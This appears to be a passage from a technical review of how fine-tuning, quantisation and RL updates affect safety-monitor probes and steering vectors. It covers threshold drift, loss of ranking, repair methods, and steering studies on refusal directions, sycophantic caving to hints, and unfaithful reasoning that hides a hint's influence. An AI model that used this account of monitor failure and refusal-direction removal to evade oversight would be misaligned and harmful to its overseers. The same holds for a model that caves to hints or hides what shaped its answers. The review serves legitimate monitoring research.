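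The formula never changes the order of two scores. If the harmful scores are shifted and stretched in the same way as the harmless ones, AUROC stays the same. The Mistral update comes close to this case. If each group of scores follows a bell curve, the threshold went from 2.3 to 1.0 standard deviations above the mean of the harmless scores, and from 0.3 above to 0.8 below the mean of the harmful ones. Both groups of scores therefore rose by a little over one standard deviation.

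To test the model, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before computing any scores for the later updates. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of these rates had barely changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed more, the model was right in 77%, while a version that allowed only a shift in the mean was right in 41%. Changes in the spread of the scores therefore matter too, and correcting only the mean would often leave the alarm rate wrong.

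*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, another of the anonymous submissions that Shire and Kim summarise, reports a simpler pattern for probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Post-training mostly just shifted their scores. Sparse dictionaries may show a related pattern. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that the base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but that their distribution changes.

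The two-moment model explains the alarm rate on a set of requests using the new scores of those same requests, so it isn't a forecast. For a practical check, Shire and Kim used only stored harmless requests and tested whether the check could detect that the alarm rate on *other* harmless requests had doubled or halved. The table covers 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer.

| Check | Damaged monitors it flagged | Undamaged monitors it cleared |
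|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from the mean and spread of stored scores | 92% | 90% |
| Share of stored requests above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

The third check is the simplest because it only requires running the stored requests through the new model and counting alarms. The last check shows why a sensitive test of change isn't enough. Almost every update changes the scores, so the test raised an alarm for nearly half of the monitors that were still on target.

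### Fine-tuning on safety data

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B themselves, so that only the training data differed. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Some copies were trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and others on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. After the same number of training steps, the error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, was five to six times as large for the safety-trained copies as for the Alpaca copies.

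In both kinds of copy, the average shift of the harmless activations was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. The cosine was between −0.001 and −0.003 for Alpaca and between 0.035 and 0.046 for the safety data, compared with a typical cosine of about 0.012 for two random directions. Even a small cosine can matter when the shift is long. After 25 steps of safety training, the shift had a length of 51, measured in standard deviations of the coordinates, and a cosine of 0.041. It therefore moved the average harmless request about 2 units (51 × 0.041) towards the harmful side. For Alpaca, the same calculation gives 0.04 units in the opposite direction.

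The error was largest after 25 training steps in every set of copies and smaller after 100 or 400. Each set came from a single training run, so this pattern may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a short fine-tune is safe.

### A turned direction and a working probe

The opposite conflict appears in Tsatsos's study, where the direction changes but the ranking is preserved. The probes were trained on XSTest, which contrasts safe requests that sound alarming with 200 unsafe ones in similar wording. Each probe was tested only on kinds of request it had not seen in training. The angle is between the difference-of-means directions in the base model and its successor.

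| Successor | Turn of the direction | AUROC of the old probe, base to successor | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reasoning | 34.9° | 0.878 to 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 to 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 35.1° | 0.908 to 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 to 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 31.2° | 0.899 to 0.903 | 0.923 |
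| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 to 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | 30.5° | 0.931 to 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 to 0.938 | 0.948 |

The changes in AUROC range from −0.011 to +0.027 and have no clear relation to the angle. With only 450 prompts, it is hard to rule out a loss of a few hundredths for some of these models. But the result held on OR-Bench, a larger set of requests from a different source, where the changes range from −0.015 to +0.053.

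The old probe sometimes does better on the successor because harmful and harmless requests are easier to separate there, as the last column shows. A probe can therefore capture a smaller share of the available separation and still rank requests better than it did before.

### Why the probe keeps more than the cosine

Tsatsos also calculated the share of that separation the old probe kept, by converting both probes' AUROCs into distances between class means, measured in within-class standard deviations, and dividing the old probe's distance by the new probe's. If the noise were equal in every direction, this share would be the cosine of the angle between the probes, as in the earlier example of a 30-degree turn. For the reasoning models, the cosines were 0.82 to 0.86 and the shares were 0.88 to 0.98.

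Tsatsos correctly points out that a probe responds only to movement along its own weights, so part of the turn may lie in directions that don't affect its output. But this explanation is incomplete, because the old probe can still separate the classes less well than a new one would. Suppose the class means in a base model differ by (3, 0), the noise has a standard deviation of 1 along both axes, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. An update turns the difference by 30 degrees, to (3, 1.73). The added difference is perpendicular to the probe's weights, so the probe's separation is still 3. A new probe could use both coordinates and reach √(3² + 1.73²) = 3.46. The old probe therefore keeps 3/3.46 = 0.87 of the available separation, which is the cosine of the 30-degree turn.

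The old probe keeps more only if the added difference is also of little use to a new probe. If the noise along the second axis has a standard deviation of 10, the added difference of 1.73 is small by comparison. The best new probe then reaches only 3.005, and the old one keeps 99.8%, although the angle is still 30 degrees. Tsatsos divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before measuring angles. This would remove the imbalance in this example, but noise often runs along combinations of coordinates, and the division doesn't remove that kind.

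In the earlier example, the whole space turned 30 degrees towards a noisy axis, so the frozen probe picked up noise along with the class difference, and its AUROC was 0.64. In this example, only the difference between the means changes, and AUROC stays at 0.98. The angle between the two concept directions is the same in both examples, so the angle alone can't be used to tell whether a frozen probe will still work.

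The evidence that the share kept generally exceeds the cosine is weak. Individual estimates for the reasoning models were uncertain by 0.11 to 0.19, and for the chat models the share was above the cosine in two cases and below it in the other two. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory. The finding that the probes still rank requests well doesn't depend on this pattern.

### Is the harm direction special?

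A turn of 30 degrees might mean that training had specifically changed how the model represents harm. To test this, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. The prompts fall into eight groups by type, and each of the 35 ways to split these groups into two sets of four gives one direction. The other three directions depend on whether the prompt begins with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after its first word, and whether it is longer than the median.

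For the reasoning models, the harm direction turned more than all 35 group directions in three families and less than all of them in the fourth, by margins of only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned further than the harm direction in every family. So a turn of about 30 degrees is ordinary for directions in these models after this kind of training.

The cosine also depends on the choice of coordinates. When Tsatsos did not divide the coordinates by the base model's standard deviations, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which group of prompts was left out. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the result. With the scaling, the cosine averaged 0.82 and varied little.

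The update preserved the ranking but changed the alarm rate. At the probes' default threshold, an estimated harm probability of one half, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's alarming but harmless requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Tsatsos's results therefore agree with Shire and Kim's more than their titles suggest, since both found that rankings were stable but the threshold was unreliable after the update.

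### Lost rankings after fine-tuning

Duan studied a wider range of updates and monitors and often found that the ranking itself got worse. The design crosses two chat models (Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) with four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes, each fitted on a different subsample. Three updates existed only for Qwen, so there are 2,520 cells instead of the full 2,880.

Five updates are forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Six use LoRA, which trains matrices added to the model. These six cover three training sets, each with the added matrices either kept separate or merged into the weights. The last update is QLoRA, which trains the added matrices on top of a quantised model.

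| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too large to be an artefact. Duan suggests that it reflects what each update has to preserve. Quantisation is meant to reproduce the original model's outputs, while fine-tuning is meant to change them. The compensated rotations showed that preserving outputs doesn't by itself preserve activations. But quantisation rounds the existing numbers, so there is no reason to expect it to rotate the activations.

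The 2,520 cells provide less evidence than 2,520 independent results would, because they come from 21 updated models and cells from the same model share its activations. The models with merged LoRA matrices are also nearly duplicates of those with separate matrices, since merging barely affects the calculation.

Duan also calls QLoRA especially damaging, but QLoRA was used only with safety data, whereas the LoRA rows average over general, safety and privacy data. The difference could come from the training data. This is a serious possibility because safety data changed the alarm rate most in Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments.

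The four monitors differed greatly in how well they survived. These figures include quantisation.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

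Quantisation accounts for a third of each monitor's cells and at most 16 of the large drops overall, so between 82% and 86% of the personal-information monitor's cells lost at least 0.05 after fine-tuning. For the refusal monitor, the share was only 8% to 12%, even though some of the fine-tuning directly targeted refusals, which shows that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the related probe.

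Duan suggests that the monitor is fragile because the presence of a name or phone number is a narrow property, which may lie along low-variance directions that training easily displaces. If so, CKA would be a poor guide to this monitor as well. A simpler factor is that two of the LoRA updates for each model trained it to rewrite text containing personal information.

Duan fitted new probes to the updated activations in 42 cells, and the median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUROC. The concept could still be decoded linearly after the update, but the old direction no longer matched it.

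### Why the studies differ on ranking

The three studies agree that an update rarely removes the concept, but they disagree about how often the frozen probe loses its ability to rank examples. The choice of layer explains part of this disagreement. Tsatsos selected the layer where the concept was easiest to read in the old model, as did Shire and Kim, while Duan reported six fixed layers, including some where the concept was hard to read. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106 at layers they had not selected.

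The token position may also matter. Duan's probes read only the activation at the prompt's last token, while the other two studies averaged activations over several or all tokens. When Shire and Kim read only the last position, one update that had previously raised AUROC by 0.003 lowered it by 0.048. They also reselected the layer and penalty for that test, so the position may not be the only cause.

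Differences in data don't resolve the disagreement. Duan's most stable monitor uses XSTest, as Tsatsos does, which seems to reconcile their results. But Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, and their ordinary probes lost an average of 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC across six layers when two Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The median loss in Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs was about 0.009, and they say they can't explain the difference.

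*Fighting the Drift*, a third anonymous submission in Shire and Kim's summary, compares frozen probes with probes refitted at each stage of post-training (supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning) in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes had already appeared after the supervised stage.

A preliminary run by Tsatsos suggests the same is true of reinforcement learning. It included publicly released models trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. Their harm directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the original, and AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But these models had hardly changed from the base model, so the results don't show what heavier reinforcement learning would do.

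At the other extreme, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes whose performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A shared starting point therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working when the model is still learning quickly.

After a model update, someone running a monitor can measure three things. The angle between the old and new directions shows whether the difference between the classes has changed direction. AUROC on labelled requests shows whether the old probe still ranks them correctly, and the false-positive rate on harmless requests shows whether the threshold is still as strict as it was. Any one of these can change while another stays the same. The angle is the least useful to the probe's owner, because the other two directly measure how the update affects the monitor's performance.

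### What each repair restores

The easiest repair is to keep the probe and change only the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless requests through each updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. With the new thresholds, the average false-positive rate on other requests was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target in the first nine cases. This method needs no new labels.

Setting a new threshold can't fix a monitor's ranking of requests if a model update has made that ranking worse. After the Mistral update, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful requests, down from 40% before the update. On the second dataset, the share fell from 71% to 63%. AUROC changed by only 0.004 to 0.006 because it averages over the whole ranking, whereas detection at a 1% threshold depends on the far end.

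Realignment is meant for probes that no longer rank texts correctly after an update. The user runs the same unlabelled texts through both models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Duan tested this in 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair. All 111 met the generous criterion of recovering half of the lost AUROC, and the results were much better than the criterion required. The personal-information probe returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted on wrongly paired texts made the probes perform worse, so correct pairing was essential.

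Realignment did not reliably restore the alarm rate. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map in 27 cases, nine from each of their two groups and nine from their own fine-tunes. The false-positive rate at the old threshold was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with a Procrustes rotation. AUROC was acceptable both before and after realignment.

One possible reason is that ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the mean, which should narrow the spread of the scores. But Shire and Kim's specific prediction about the spread, made on this basis, failed, so this may be at most a partial explanation. After a Procrustes rotation, the remaining error was almost entirely in the mean and spread of the scores. The two-moment model matched the resulting rate within a factor of 1.5 every time, which suggests setting a new threshold after the rotation.

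A third approach rescales the probe's inputs. A probe usually subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the owner can recompute these numbers on the new model. Recomputing them from equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, as in the probe's training data, brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times the target. Recomputing them from a sample of traffic in which only 1% of requests were harmful gave a rate 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and over 20 times on the other.

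This happens because the mean lies halfway between harmful and harmless requests when the classes are balanced, but very close to the harmless ones when only 1% of traffic is harmful. Subtracting the second mean instead of the first raises every score by nearly half the distance between the classes. On the first dataset, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a distance of two standard deviations, so scores rise by about one standard deviation, and a 1% false-positive rate becomes roughly 9%.

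| Repair | Needs | Ranking | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Stored harmless requests | Unchanged | Restored |
| Rescaled inputs | Balanced harmful and harmless requests | Little change expected | Mostly restored |
| Procrustes map | The same texts in both models | Mostly restored | Often still wrong |
| Ridge map | The same texts in both models | Mostly restored | Wrong in all 27 cases |
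| New probe | New activations for labelled requests | Restored | Needs a new threshold |

The entry for ranking under a Procrustes map needs a qualification, because Duan doesn't specify how the successful maps were fitted. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an unrestricted affine map restored the probes in all nine cases, but a rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. Full recovery also required stretching or mixing activations along about 16 to 64 directions. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the Drift* likewise found that realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes did not match a refitted probe, and could even do worse than leaving the old probe unchanged.

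Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid repairs with their anchored probes, which describe an activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples. After the refusal training, these probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 of AUROC on the smaller Qwen model and at most 0.012 on the larger one, less than ordinary probes lost. In these tests, the anchors' activations came from the old model, so the angles did depend on the coordinates. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model would cancel any rotation, but it did not generally improve the results, and with 512 training examples it increased the AUROC loss on the smaller model to about 0.06. Ignoring rotations therefore does not explain why these probes were robust. They also combine all layers, and versions that used one layer at a time did much worse.

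A repaired monitor still measures only what its labels describe. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, the last of the four submissions that Shire and Kim summarise, reports that a harm probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that refuses harmful requests less reliably than the original. *The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless requests used to set it came from the population for which the owner had validated the original threshold.

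## Steering: when similar directions act differently and different ones act alike

A probe's accuracy depends on how activations vary along its direction. A steering vector changes the activations, so its effect also depends on how later layers process the change. The cosine between two steering vectors doesn't account for that processing. Experiments have found steering vectors with a high cosine that have different effects, and nearly perpendicular ones that have similar effects.

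### Similar vectors with unequal effects

A language model may abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) calls this caving. In chat format, the base model Llama-3.1-8B chose the suggested wrong answer on 18% of the paper's test prompts. A successor trained on example conversations (the "tuned model" below) did so on 78%.

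Gupta and colleagues used prompts without hints to compute three vectors, each the difference between two mean activations at the last token. They added each vector to the base model's activations at layer 12 or 14.

| Vector added to the base model | Cosine with the first vector (layers 12 and 14) | Suggested wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model minus base, multiple-choice questions | 1 | 87%, 88% |
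| Base with eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, minus base without them | 0.64, 0.72 | 53%, 62% |
| Tuned model minus base, other prompts | 0.70, 0.68 | 28% |
| Random direction | About 0 | 18%, 17% |

The second and third vectors are about equally similar to the first, but one causes far more caving than the other. Gupta and colleagues conclude that they can learn little from the cosine alone.

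They added each vector at its natural length, so a shorter vector could have a weaker effect just because it is shorter. Length probably doesn't explain the result for the dialogue vector, because doubling or tripling that vector in an earlier run never increased caving. They report no such test for the third vector.

Two steering vectors can have a cosine well above chance even when neither has much effect. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also added hints to multiple-choice questions, but measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Their basic vector is the mean activation over responses that mention the hint minus the mean over responses that don't. For Qwen-3.5 9B, they computed one vector from each of three question sets and a fourth from all three combined. The cosines between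 these vectors ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, yet steering had almost no effect on two of the sets and raised the rate of mentions by only about 5 percentage points on the third, GPQA (difficult science questions).

These vectors don't act differently from one another, since they all do very little. They do show that several datasets can yield related directions that barely affect behaviour. A comparison between two sizes of Gemma 3 supports this. Nguyen and colleagues computed vectors for four kinds of hint at one middle layer, using template responses. The average cosine between the vectors was 0.88 in both the 4-billion and the 12-billion-parameter model, but steering reliably increased mentions only in the larger one. (The steering experiments used other layers, so this comparison is indirect.)

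### What the later layers respond to

Let h be the activation at the steering layer and F(h) a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. For a short vector v,

F(h + v) ≈ F(h) + g·v,

where g is the gradient of F, which describes how much F changes with each coordinate of h. Two vectors u and v have the same effect on F if g·u = g·v. In 4,096 dimensions, the vectors perpendicular to g fill 4,095 dimensions. Adding one of them to v can change its cosine with u to almost anything, while its effect on F stays the same.

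Now suppose u and v have the same length, u has a cosine of a with g, and v has a cosine of c with u. The cosine between v and g can then be anywhere in the range

ca ± √(1 − c²) √(1 − a²).

If u points exactly along g, then a = 1 and v has exactly c times the effect of u. But a useful steering vector can be far from g. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.7, the range is −0.56 to 0.84, so v could be about four times as strong as u, or nearly three times as strong in the opposite direction.

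If u and v have a cosine of about 0.7 and the part of v perpendicular to u is random, v should have about 70% of u's effect. The dialogue vector roughly fits this, producing 51% and 63% of the first vector's increase in caving, with cosines of 0.64 and 0.72. The third vector produced only about 14% of the increase, despite a cosine of about 0.7.

A gradient describes how a small change affects one behaviour. To describe all the effects, we need the matrix J that converts that change into a change in the final activation. As a simplified example, suppose J keeps the first of two coordinates and divides the second by 100.

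| Two steering vectors | Cosine | Change in the final activation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) and (1, −5) | −0.92 | (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) | 0.995 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | (1, 0.01) and (0, 0.01) | 0.01 |

The first two vectors point in nearly opposite directions but have nearly the same effect, because they differ along the axis that barely affects the later layers. The other two are similar, but one has 100 times the effect of the other.

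The last column replaces the dot product u·v with uᵀJᵀJv. This is similar to the Mahalanobis cosine for probes, but the weights depend on how strongly the later layers respond instead of how much the data vary.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) gives an early example of different directions acting alike. Jacob G-W started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat reply with Python code, even to a question about building a bomb, then searched for a perpendicular vector at layer 8 that produced the same average activation at layer 16. Repeating the search, with each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones, gave hundreds of vectors that made the model write code. After about 800, the vectors began to fail, and many later ones produced refusals or harmful answers instead.

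A single sensitive direction g could explain why hundreds of perpendicular vectors all make the model write code, so the model need not represent "write code" in hundreds of separate ways. The squared cosines between g and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can have an average squared cosine of at most 1/800, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035. A vector with so small a cosine has to be long to have much effect. The original vector had length 7 and the new ones about 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has the same first-order effect as one of length 7 with a cosine of 0.10.

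When Jacob G-W shortened some of the new vectors to length 7, they stopped working. The average of the first 20 vectors also failed, but this is weak evidence against a shared direction because averaging shortens the vectors. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20/√20, or about 4.5. After a reader pointed this out, Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, and they made the model write code again. The results were more mixed for the three other behaviours in the experiment.

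Another reader steered the model with these vectors on a harmless question about feeding a cat. The activations at layer 16 were very similar to one another, while random vectors produced dissimilar ones. The search that found the vectors had optimised for this similarity, but on a different question. However, the vectors are unusually long, and the model may never use most of their directions on ordinary text.

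Nguyen and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors without requiring them to be perpendicular. They computed two vectors as differences of means. They trained two others by gradient descent to make the model likely to write sentences acknowledging the hint. The cosines between the two kinds of vector were at most 0.04 in absolute value in all three models. On MMLU, each of the four vectors increased mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 points in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

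The cosines come from GPQA, though, where the basic vector's effect on this model was only 6 points, with a margin of error of 9. The low cosines and the large, similar effects therefore belong to vectors from different question sets. Nguyen and colleagues also don't list any experiments that steer with random vectors. If any disturbance of the same size made Gemma mention the hint more often, all four methods would appear equivalent.

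They also cite a vector from a third question set, BBH, which worked on MMLU even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. This is weaker evidence because one vector came from layer 3 and the other from layer 10, and a concept's direction often changes between layers.

### Eleven directions for refusal

Arditi and colleagues made chat models refuse harmless requests by adding a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These include refusals of harmful requests, such as those for hate speech, of requests too incomplete to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a person.

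In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions for different kinds of refusal ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because directions for the same kind of refusal had an average cosine above 0.97 when computed from different prompts. The choice of harmless prompts may explain some of the low values. Ten of the directions were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts, and the lowest cosine among them was 0.13. The cosine of −0.06 involves a direction computed with a different pool.

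Joad and colleagues steered the model with each direction and measured how often it refused 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. They conclude that all the directions act like a single control knob for refusal. Their main results for Gemma come from a steering strength at which the model refused at least 92% of each kind of prompt, whichever direction they added. Vectors with quite different effects would look alike at that strength, so results at lower strengths are more informative.

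| Direction | Strength | Refused when it should | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 30 | 92% | 38% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Inappropriate topics | 30 | 99% | 60% |
| Professional advice | 30 | 98% | 82% |

At strength 30, the share of harmless prompts the model refuses ranges from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so vectors of equal length are not interchangeable. But doubling the strength of the "person" direction gives almost the same rates as the crime direction, although the cosine between them is only 0.41. Much of the difference between directions is therefore in how far a vector of a given length moves the model along a shared trade-off.

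The trade-off varies somewhat between directions. The directions for professional advice and inappropriate topics have a cosine of 0.73 and produce nearly equal rates of correct refusal, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts is 22 percentage points higher with the advice direction. With 100 harmless prompts, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The wording of the refusals also differs. When Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady, steering with the direction for incomplete requests made it say it didn't understand, while steering with the "person" direction made it say it was an AI and couldn't steal. A language model sorted 25 steered responses per direction by the reason they gave. All 25 for the "person" direction cited the model's limitations, and all 25 for the professional advice direction cited safety or ethics. The contrast was weaker in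 Llama 3 8B. Refusing and giving a particular reason are different behaviours with different gradients, so two vectors can have the same effect on one and different effects on the other.

Removing the directions produced more varied results than adding them. In Gemma, removing the crime direction stopped 14% of refusals, while removing any of the other ten stopped at most 4%. In Qwen-7B-Chat, removing the direction for unsupported requests stopped 0.9%, while removing one for unsafe requests stopped 59.5%. Adding a direction can cause refusal if it has a large enough component along the gradient, but removing it prevents refusal only if the later layers can't produce refusal from what remains.

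Joad and colleagues also report that removing one direction, built from all 11 kinds of refusal, stopped 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models. But their appendix lists these figures for directions built in other ways, and gives averages of only 35% to 46% for directions built from three prompts of each kind. The evidence that a single direction captures what all the refusals share is therefore weaker than the main text suggests.

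The paper's explanation for the similar steering effects is that the different kinds of refusal share dictionary features. Vectors built from ten refusal features had strong effects, while vectors built from random features had much weaker ones, which supports this explanation. The overlap between the lists of top features is harder to interpret. At layer 20, 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all 11 kinds of refusal. But a sparse dictionary activates few features at any one token, so many of the 1,000 may never have been active on these prompts. Inactive features would tie at a score of zero, and the same ones could then have entered every list.

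### What predicts reliable steering

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) investigates why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question i, he subtracted the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it, giving a difference dᵢ. The steering vector s is the mean of these differences.

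The best-supported predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between each dᵢ and s. In datasets with higher agreement, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer answers the wrong way. Braun's explanation is that a single vector approximates a behaviour well only if the examples move activations in a consistent direction.

Vector length may account for part of the correlation. If every dᵢ has length 1, the average cosine is

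mean of (dᵢ·s)/‖s‖ = ‖s‖²/‖s‖ = ‖s‖.

Higher agreement then automatically gives a longer steering vector, which would have a larger effect if added without rescaling. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations.

Agreement among examples is also different from the stability of their mean. Suppose each difference has length 1 and a cosine of a with the true mean direction, and the remaining parts are random. The mean of n differences then has a cosine of about

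a / √(a² + (1 − a²)/n)

with the true direction. With a = 0.2 and n = 100, this is 0.90. A researcher could recompute the vector from new examples and find nearly the same direction, even though the individual examples hardly agree. In Braun's data, most vectors computed from 100 examples had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500, although many of the behaviours remained hard to steer. The more steerable datasets reached a stable vector with fewer examples.

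Braun also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were further apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between probe AUROC and steering effect across four kinds of hint. They had little chance of finding one, because the AUROCs ranged only from 0.61 to 0.70 and the probes overfitted their training data. Braun's 36 datasets are better evidence, but they cover only one model and one question format.

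Both studies suggest that the effect depends more on what someone is trying to steer than on how they built the vector. Braun compared vectors built from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and datasets that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others.

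Nguyen and colleagues applied steering vectors from one question set to another. The transferred vector's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the target set's own vector, but only 0.22 with its own effect on the set it came from. The first correlation is high partly because both effects were measured on the same questions. When they used separate halves of the questions, it fell to 0.75, which is still much higher than 0.22.

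### Testing vectors by intervention

When two steering vectors u and v are short, comparing Ju with Jv predicts whether their effects will be alike, and J can be computed without steering the model. But practical steering vectors are often too long for this approximation. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, tripling a vector didn't increase caving, and the coding vectors had no effect at length 7 but worked at about 20. Gradients can help narrow down the candidates, but the final test has to steer the model at the strength that will be used in practice, and its result holds only for the behaviours and prompts tested.

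The most basic control is a random vector of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.016, so a vector with a cosine of 0.2 is about 13 times as strong. Gupta and colleagues used one random direction. It left caving at the base model's level, so the other vectors' effects didn't come simply from disturbing the activations. Several random directions would make a better control.

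A vector that has a larger effect than a random one isn't necessarily specific to one concept. As with cosines, a difference of means for an unrelated concept, or one computed with shuffled labels, is a stricter control. In Gupta and colleagues' work, the tuned-minus-base vector from other prompts served as a similar control. It increased caving by 10 points, while the random direction had no effect.

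Steering can also change many individual responses while barely changing the average. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma 12B on GPQA questions with a hint about the grading code, about 15% of responses began to mention the hint and about 15% stopped, for a net change of only 1 percentage point. The effect was much more consistent on MMLU with a different hint, where 29% of responses began to mention the hint and only 3% stopped.

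Two vectors can match on the target behaviour and differ in their side effects. In the caving experiment, steering the base model with the first vector gave it a caving rate close to the tuned model's, but without a hint the steered model answered only 40% of questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering increased the share of incoherent responses by 2 to 3 percentage points and lowered Gemma 12B's MMLU accuracy by 7 points.

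Even an increase in the target behaviour can mean different things. Steering a model to mention hints is meant to reveal when a hint influenced its answer. On MMLU, the share of responses choosing the suggested answer that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. On GPQA, it fell only from 39% to 37%, although mentions rose by 7 points overall, because most of the new mentions came from responses that hadn't followed the hint.

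The same tests are necessary when a successor replaces the steered model. Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models, so a vector can transfer within a family. Between separately trained models, side effects differed widely even when each model used its own vector. Even within a family, further training can change the later layers as well as the concept direction. If it changes the gradient, the old vector can be too weak or too strong even when its cosine with the new model's own vector is 1.

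Gupta and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this can happen. They compared two models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which made both more susceptible to hints. They then swapped attention patterns between each model's two versions in six middle layers, so each token drew on earlier tokens in the same proportions as in the other version. For hints that suggest an answer, this moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Much of the change was therefore in how those layers used information from the prompt. They didn't test an old steering vector on the newer versions, but its strength might need resetting after such an update, like a monitor's threshold.

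## Whether a concept is one direction or a subspace

Several quite different vectors can make a chat model refuse. Refusal may take up several dimensions of activation space, or the vectors may all share a component along one direction that the later layers respond to. Which explanation is right affects whether cosines or principal angles are the better measure.

### Lines, cones, subspaces and curved surfaces

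In the simplest case, a concept is represented by a line, which consists of all multiples of one vector v. Moving one way along the line strengthens the concept, and moving the other way weakens it.

A cone contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular unit vectors. If refusal is a cone, adding any vector in the cone makes the model more likely to refuse.

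A linear subspace can hold the information about a concept, but its vectors can't all strengthen the concept. Because a subspace allows negative coefficients, it contains the opposite of each of its vectors.

A concept can also lie on a curved shape, such as a circle. Adding two points on a circle usually gives a point that isn't on it.

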